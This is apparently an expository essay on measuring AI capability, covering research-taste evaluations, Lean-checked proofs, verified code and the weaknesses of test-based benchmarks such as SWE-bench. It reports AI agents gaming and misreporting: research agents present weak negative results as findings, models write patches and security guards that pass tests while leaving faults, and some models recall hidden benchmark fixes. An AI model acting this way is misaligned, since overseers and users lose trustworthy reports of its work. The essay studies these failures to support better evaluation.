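Experiments on AI research give better evidence, because the researchers chose the tasks and knew how they would judge the results. Agents can already do very well on tasks with a clear score. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result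 also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Research needs ideas worth testing, and even a perfect check on every result would not supply them. In the Epoch AI report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure judgement separately from coding. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight AI research tasks has a numerical score and a budget of 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The model is compared with the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

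The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This is the best evidence so far that judgement can improve as fast as coding. Models have become much better at deciding which experiment to run, even though no program scores those decisions individually. But each sequence of decisions ends in a score, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and fixed the research problem in advance. We can therefore learn little from the results about projects where nobody can tell for months whether the work is going well, or where the hard part is finding a question worth asking.

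Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on projects closer to that kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They introduced the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two such questions, with six days, $3,000 of model use per question, and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

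The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. But they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted throughout never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Faults that a checker could point out remained because the agents did not know how to repair the research or when to start again.

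Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all of the failures, though stronger models have appeared since. Still, the study compares checkable and uncheckable work within the same project, so it doesn't rely on comparing two different benchmarks. The agents' engineering skill carried over to a question with no automatic score, but they did not show the same skill at deciding what would answer it.

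### How much of the gap is an artefact?

Plotting progress requires a score that means the same thing for old and new models. Automatic checks make such scores easy to produce, but the METR note points out that anything a program can grade can also become a training environment. The abilities that are easiest to plot are therefore likely to be ones developers have trained hard. This could make the gap look larger than it would be with equal training. It also weakens Anthropic's claim about a single curve, since the capabilities Anthropic "can measure" may not be typical of the rest.

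Without an automatic check, researchers have to rely on human judges, who disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experts at choosing between safety research proposals. Each model's score was uncertain by about ten percentage points, so a year of moderate progress could go undetected. A verdict with a high threshold also hides progress, because a model that improves from writing hopeless papers to writing nearly publishable ones still gets rejected each time.

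Whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the scale used to measure it. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier began doubling much faster in December 2025, but the models' final scores relative to the expert, taken from the same runs, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can hold if each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, because a researcher who becomes twice as efficient then raises the final score by only that amount.

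METR's scale has a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although systematic errors could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

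No comparable series exists for work without a score, so we have good evidence that AI is worse at such work but little evidence about whether the gap is growing. Repeating a human-judged test on successive models would help. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run shadow evaluations on more papers with newer models. If the original authors began to accept the results, that would be evidence of carry-over that did not depend on an automatic score.

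## How much of mathematics and software can be proved correct by machine?

Certificates are easiest to find in mathematics, because a proof is already supposed to be an argument that anyone can check. With a proof assistant, someone writes a theorem and its proof in an exact language, and a program checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

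Almost any conventional proof has a formal version, since set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, translates into a logic very close to Lean's. By Gödel's theorem, any system of this kind leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof, but mathematicians seldom run into them. Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of formalising proofs.

### What Lean checks and what a person must read

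This short theorem says that a whole number added to itself is even:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k : Nat, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement: for every whole number n there is a whole number k with n + n = 2·k. The third line is the proof term, which here is a pair made up of a value for k and a reason why that value works. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the checking, handles it like this:

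1. It puts n in place of k, which leaves n + n = 2·n to prove.
2. It looks up Nat.two_mul, a library theorem that it has already checked, and gets 2·n = n + n.
3. It swaps the two sides, as ".symm" instructs, and compares the result with what it needed. They match, so it accepts.

If the third line had given n + 1 as the value of k, the kernel would have needed a proof that n + n = 2·(n + 1), found none, and rejected the theorem. Longer proofs usually contain commands that call search programs, and an AI may have written the whole proof. Neither the search programs nor the AI needs to be trustworthy, because whatever they produce must end up as a proof term that the kernel accepts.

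A person still has to read the first two lines and know what their symbols mean. If k could be any real number, Lean would still accept a proof, but the theorem would no longer be about evenness, since 7 is also twice a real number (3.5). The theorem could still be called "double_is_even", because Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a misstatement of the opposite kind in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3) are false, because Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody will find a valid proof, but misstatements that are true and weaker than intended are dangerous.

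### Can the kernel be wrong?

Capable AI models are a hard test of a kernel's soundness. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple repeated calculation, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one argument in a certain kind of definition, which let the proof hide an invalid expression there. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

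The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another language. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. But Kumar's copy of nanoda was a week old, and nanoda's author had already fixed the unrelated bug that let the proof through. An up-to-date copy would apparently have rejected the proof and provided such a case. Two checkers are therefore better than one, though a prover that searches both for faults can get a false proof past them. Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

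### The large proofs of 2026

Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years by hand. AI has since cut the time for much larger proofs to weeks.

| Theorem | Time taken | Lines of formal proof | Situation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 20 work-years, by hand | 500,000 | Known proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million | Known proof, published in 1995 |
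| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million | Known proof, about 15,000 pages |
| Riemann hypothesis | Months, including finding the proof | About 17 million | Open problem |

The Fermat proof is the best documented example. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes dozens of Claude agents working under one researcher, whose mathematical input was limited to occasional remarks about what to do next. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded on a platform that kept a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, so that each agent could pick one to prove. Certificates suit this division of labour well because an agent can build on a theorem that Lean has checked without having to trust the agent that proved it.

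Some theorems can be formalized on smaller budgets. Anthropic's researchers also formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days with three personal subscriptions. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can verify their own results.

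The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom Math formalized the proof and found many errors in the published arguments. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most were typographical slips, faulty tables or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The classification was correct, as mathematicians had believed, but parts of the argument they had relied on for decades needed repair.

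The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof, called the de Bruijn factor, varies widely among these projects. Axiom's formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, announced in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, took about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 per page. The classification took about 2,900 lines per page. Fermat took about 100,000 lines per page of Andrew Wiles's 129-page paper, presumably because most of the work went into earlier results that Wiles could cite. Much of the effort therefore goes into background that later projects could reuse, if the code is good enough.

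In September the blog Computational Complexity (2026) guessed that the factor was very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of the field's theorems had formal proofs. A month later OpenAI released a proof of the field's Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

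With Fermat and the classification, experts already believed the result. With the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, almost all the confidence came from the certificate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof in November as Lean code without a readable paper. He said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Within a day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib had certified it, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports, after checking four things:

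- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

The full compilation covered 175,187 files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda then checked the exported proof in only about 28 minutes. Verification at this scale can still require powerful hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine, he ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores.

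On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a second attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it was posted, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### What a Lean proof leaves uncertified

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to trust because Mathlib already had it. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions essential to the statement of the classification, many of them for groups that Mathlib lacks. He has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom managed to prove it.

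That evidence rules out some errors better than others. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a mistake in a definition removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. If a definition were so loose that the list included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof can't rule out that mistake.

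Sometimes the Lean code leaves out the main theorem. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, and Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases (13%), the paper's main theorem was missing from the code. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than it did, so anyone who assumed that a theorem was proved because it came with Lean code was mistaken, not misled.

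The written argument may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. A reader who knew only that "the proof has been formalized" would have believed the wrong factorization. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But the certificate doesn't cover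 the lemmas as written, which are what a mathematician would want to reuse.

Another question is whether people understand the proofs. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans appeared to understand almost none of them yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, compared the paper to the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

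Several leading formalizers think a correct proof that nobody can use has little value. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe a team that received AI-written code for a theorem about sphere packing, tried to clean it up, and found it better to throw the code away and start again. Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either. This seems to conflict with Buzzard's comment in Anthropic's announcement that such code is now robust enough to build on, though code can be robust enough for one project's agents and still be useless to other people. They make an exception for Navier–Stokes, where the written proof was mostly incomprehensible and the Lean version is why few people now doubt the result. On this view, a certificate is most valuable when the result is new and badly explained, as is the case for a good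 deal of AI mathematics.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because of this gap between proving and understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names and in public. They must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a technically strong paper for a poor talk alone. None of the new rules requires a formal proof. The limit on papers is mainly meant to reduce volume (STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number), but the video rule makes sense only if a correct proof no longer shows that its authors understand it.

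### Proving programs correct

A proof assistant can also treat a program as a mathematical object and prove that it meets a specification on every input, which no finite test suite can do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification must require that the output be in ascending order and that it contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. These two conditions completely specify sorting, but most programs need far more.

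The classic demonstration is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core that controls memory and hardware, unrelated to Lean's kernel). Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that they had proved 8,700 lines of C correct with about 200,000 lines of proof. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools. Each line of C therefore needed about 23 lines of proof and, excluding work on the tools, over two hours of work. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2.2 person-years. With that much work required, proof made sense only for small programs whose failure would be very expensive.

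Two studies that searched for bugs in verified software suggest that the proofs held for the parts they covered. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) tested many compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. The early bugs in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. After those were fixed, six years of processor time spent on testing found no case of CompCert producing wrong code.

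In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, mostly because the developers had made wrong assumptions about how these behave. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. This is less comforting for users than the CompCert result, because bugs in the unverified code can still make a server lose data.

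### AI-written verified code

In 2025 AI models were poor at proving programs correct in Lean and fairly good at it in languages with more automation. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) tested models on 189 small Lean tasks. The best general-purpose model wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51%, but a successful proof for only 4%. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave models a specification and asked for a program with a proof. Models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps. Agents have since written tens of millions of lines of Lean proofs, so these success rates are surely out of date.

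A recent example is con-leche, a proof checker for Lean that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). "Consistent" means, roughly, that the checker cannot accept a proof of a falsehood, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

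The remaining risk is in the parts around the verified program, where the 2017 study found its bugs. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still make con-leche accept a bad proof. De Moura's colleague Joachim Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a fault. But the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so trusting con-leche still requires some trust in that kernel.

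A proof checker is an unusually favourable case for verification. Its specification is short, it barely interacts with the outside world, and the people who wanted it were experts in formal proof. Con-leche is good evidence that AI can now do work like the seL4 verification, but weak evidence that it could verify a payroll system.

### Which software has a specification?

As proofs take less work, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the total. Specifications are rarely as short as the one for sorting. Even seL4's top-level specification ran to about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the kernel's C code. It was worth writing because it would stay valid for years and everything else on the machine depended on the kernel.

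| Kind of software | What a specification would say | Does a stable one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | The output program behaves as the source program does | Yes, once someone has defined both languages exactly |
| Cryptography | The code computes the function in the published standard | Yes, though leaks through timing need separate conditions |
| Parsers, which read file formats | The program accepts exactly the valid files | Often, but many formats have vague standards |
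| Operating-system kernels | Every call has the effect that an abstract model describes | Yes, but it is long |
| Business logic | Invoices, taxes and discounts follow the rules | Partly; the rules change and may be as long as the program |
| User interfaces | People can find what they need | Only for fragments, such as every button being reachable |
| Whole products | Customers get something they want | No; companies often find out by releasing it |

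How much software can be proved correct depends on how much someone wants to prove about it. A shopping app has no complete specification, but its developers can still prove that it never charges a card twice for one order. Some guarantees are already routine. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that could misuse memory in certain ways, so programmers get a sound check on that property without writing their own specification.

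Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the world's code falls into each group. Counting lines would be a poor guide, because a few thousand lines of cryptography may protect every payment a company takes, while most of its programmers work on screens and business rules that will change next year.

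## What does a passing test suite show about software?

Most programs have no complete specification, so their developers rely on test suites instead of proofs. Suppose a shop charges $5 for delivery on orders under $50 and nothing on larger orders or orders of exactly $50. Its developer writes one test that checks that delivery costs $5 on a $20 order and another that checks that it is free on an $80 order. A program that wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50 passes both tests, and so does a program that only stores those two answers.

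More tests would catch these faults, but nobody can test every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would take 585 years to try them all. A pass is still evidence that the program is correct, because many wrong programs would have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how the tester chose the tests and how the developer arrived at the program.

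### What 300 passing tests show

The strength of the evidence from passing tests can be calculated exactly when the tests are drawn at random from the inputs that users give the program. If the program fails on a fraction p of those inputs, the probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails 1% of the time or more would therefore pass 300 tests with a probability of at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n random tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

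This is a modest guarantee for widely used software. A service that handles a million requests a day could pass 300 tests and still fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes three million tests.

The bound also has conditions that ordinary test suites don't meet. The tests must be a random sample of real use, but developers usually pick inputs by hand. A well-chosen test at exactly $50 may be more useful than a hundred random ones, but no formula converts hand-picked tests into a failure rate. The developer must also not have tuned the program to the tests. If someone revises a program until all 300 tests pass, only fresh tests can measure its failure rate. AI coding agents normally revise their code this way.

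### Why search weakens a test suite

Anyone who picks a program because it passed the tests needs to know what proportion of passing programs are correct. That proportion depends on the tests and on how many of the candidates are correct. The table shows what happens when 10,000 candidate patches (proposed changes to a program) go through tests that pass every correct patch and some incorrect ones.

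| Share of candidates that are right | Share of wrong ones that pass | Right patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Share of passing patches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 6,000 | 1,000 | 86% |
| 1% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 20% | 5% | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |

The tests in the second row let through a much smaller share of wrong patches than those in the first, but a patch that passes them is far less likely to be correct, because 99 of every 100 candidates were wrong. The same problem arises when a program generates huge numbers of candidates and keeps whatever passes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of the problem. In one set of 1,988 test-passing patches from an older automatic repair tool, only 83 (4%) were correct.

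Language models do much better because more of their candidates are right, as in the last row. But revising code against tests can still select for wrong patches. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches for 449 tasks, and 229 of its first attempts passed AI-written tests. Of those, 50 failed other tests that the model had not seen. After the system revised its patches against the AI-written tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of these failed the unseen tests. Revision therefore increased the number of passing patches by 22 and the number of wrong patches that passed by 14.

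The table also holds constant the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, but RLVR can raise that share if the model finds a kind of wrong program that passes reliably.

### How many passing patches are wrong?

The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that a developer later fixed. An agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the developer's fix and some older tests that check whether the patch broke anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

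Three groups have since looked for wrong patches among those that passed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests, ran them on both the agent's patch and the human fix, and reviewed any differences themselves. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test left out the x and y values at the same points. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each list separately and then raised an error if the lists had different lengths, so it passed that test but failed when only an x value was missing.

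In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran each project's whole test suite, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer had changed. They then had a model write tests that exposed differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the human fix, and inspected a sample of the patches that behaved differently.

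The largest study, Yu, Cao and colleagues' *SWE-ABS* (2026), covered patches from the 30 leading agents. A model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. In one task, a program passes a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

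| Study | Passing patches examined | How the researchers judged them | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, on the 26 Verified tasks where they found weak tests | Extra AI-written tests and manual review | 15.7% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877, from three agents | The projects' full test suites | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | The same 877 | Comparison with the human fix, extrapolated from a sample of 77 | About 11% |
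| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | Tests written to catch plausible wrong patches | 19.8% |

How many faulty patches a test suite catches depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the UTBoost tests on their 11,041 patches and rejected only 105, or about 1%, while their own tests rejected 2,184. With these stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

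The 19.8% rejection rate may be somewhat too high. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the human fix that a correct patch need not share. They repaired those tests, but about 500 of the 2,184 rejections still come from those tasks. Without those rejections, the rate would be about 15%.

Inspection by hand doesn't settle every case either. Of the 77 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected, they judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The patches behaved differently from the human fix, but it was often unclear from the original report which behaviour its author wanted. Writing more tests does not close this specification gap unless someone decides what the program should do.

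A pass also depends on the software that runs the tests. SWE-bench uses a program to read test results from a log, and that program misread entries that ran over two lines. After fixing it, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified that had been wrongly recorded as passing. Wu and colleagues describe an older setup for repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the patched version of PHP was used to help determine whether its own tests passed.

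### Would maintainers accept the patch?

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would real submissions. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

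The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

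Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Code quality did not improve steadily from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4, but GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Anthropic models. The figure of one half may be out of date, because the most recent model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after criticism. On the other hand, the tasks were small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and reviewers would find more to object to in a larger patch.

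The 68% is a reason to be cautious about using human judgement as a standard. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118 of them (62%).

### When tests reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description. A correct patch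 that used another name would fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

A model is more likely to pass such tests if it has seen the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning which release had introduced it.

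About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% by June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog. That means it passed 475 tasks. Only 418 tasks are not faulty, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. Perhaps those tasks were more solvable than the engineers thought, or perhaps the model remembered or guessed the missing details. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

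METR's maintainers found much less of this error. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests should be most common. METR's sample is also so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%.

How often this problem occurs depends on how people build the benchmark. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) used a program to search for tests that rely on names or file locations missing from the task description. Of 98 tasks in one benchmark, 25 had such a test. Parts of the code with this problem failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it. Across four other benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of tasks when the descriptions were release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost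 none when someone had written or screened the tasks to match their tests. Careful writing or screening can therefore remove most of these errors, because a missing name is easy to add once someone notices it.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after its audit and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that incomplete work could pass. Scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Companies still use coding rankings to choose tools. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published ranking should come with an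 audit of its tests, including a second score on the tasks that survive the audit.

### What tests rarely touch

A program that repeats the same rule in five places can pass every test and still cause trouble a year later, when someone changes the rule in only four of them. Tests of current behaviour don't measure how easy the code will be to change. Automatic tools can flag some symptoms of poor design, such as duplicated code, but whether a design suits a project depends on what the developers will want to do next.

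Testing works less well for security. The 3/n bound applies to inputs that users happen to supply, but an attacker looks for an input that fails, so even a failure rate of one in a billion may offer no protection. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 repair six serious security holes. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing the program's behaviour. Sometimes they added a fragile guard that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The researchers chose complex holes, so the result does not describe routine repairs.

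Even good projects have many faults that their tests miss. SWE-sweep, a benchmark from researchers at Meta, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere, collects 4,100 past bugs from 100 real projects. It includes only bugs that a careful reader could find from the code itself, and many were present in the same version of a project. An agent gets the code with no hint about what is wrong, and its repairs must not break the project's existing tests. The best model fixed 9.5% of the bugs, as 杨 (2026) reports in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*.

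A passing test suite also may not show that the program is what someone asked for. SWE-CoWork places agents in a simulated software company where 26 colleagues have different and sometimes conflicting pieces of the requirements. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Some of this gap presumably arises because one failed test can make a whole assignment count as incomplete. But the agents also had to find out what to build, whereas SWE-bench tasks mostly specify this.

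### Ports and reference programs

Tests work much better when the job is to make a program that behaves like an existing one, because the existing program determines most of the right answers.

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, is the largest well-documented case. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of the model working at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The same tests worked on both versions because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs. On one operating system, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version after it had passed the suite on every platform, and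 confirmed that no tests had been skipped.

The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, but a similar Rust command skips that code in the version that users receive. One feature needed a step inside such a command, so it broke for users even though it worked for the developers. Another fault cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

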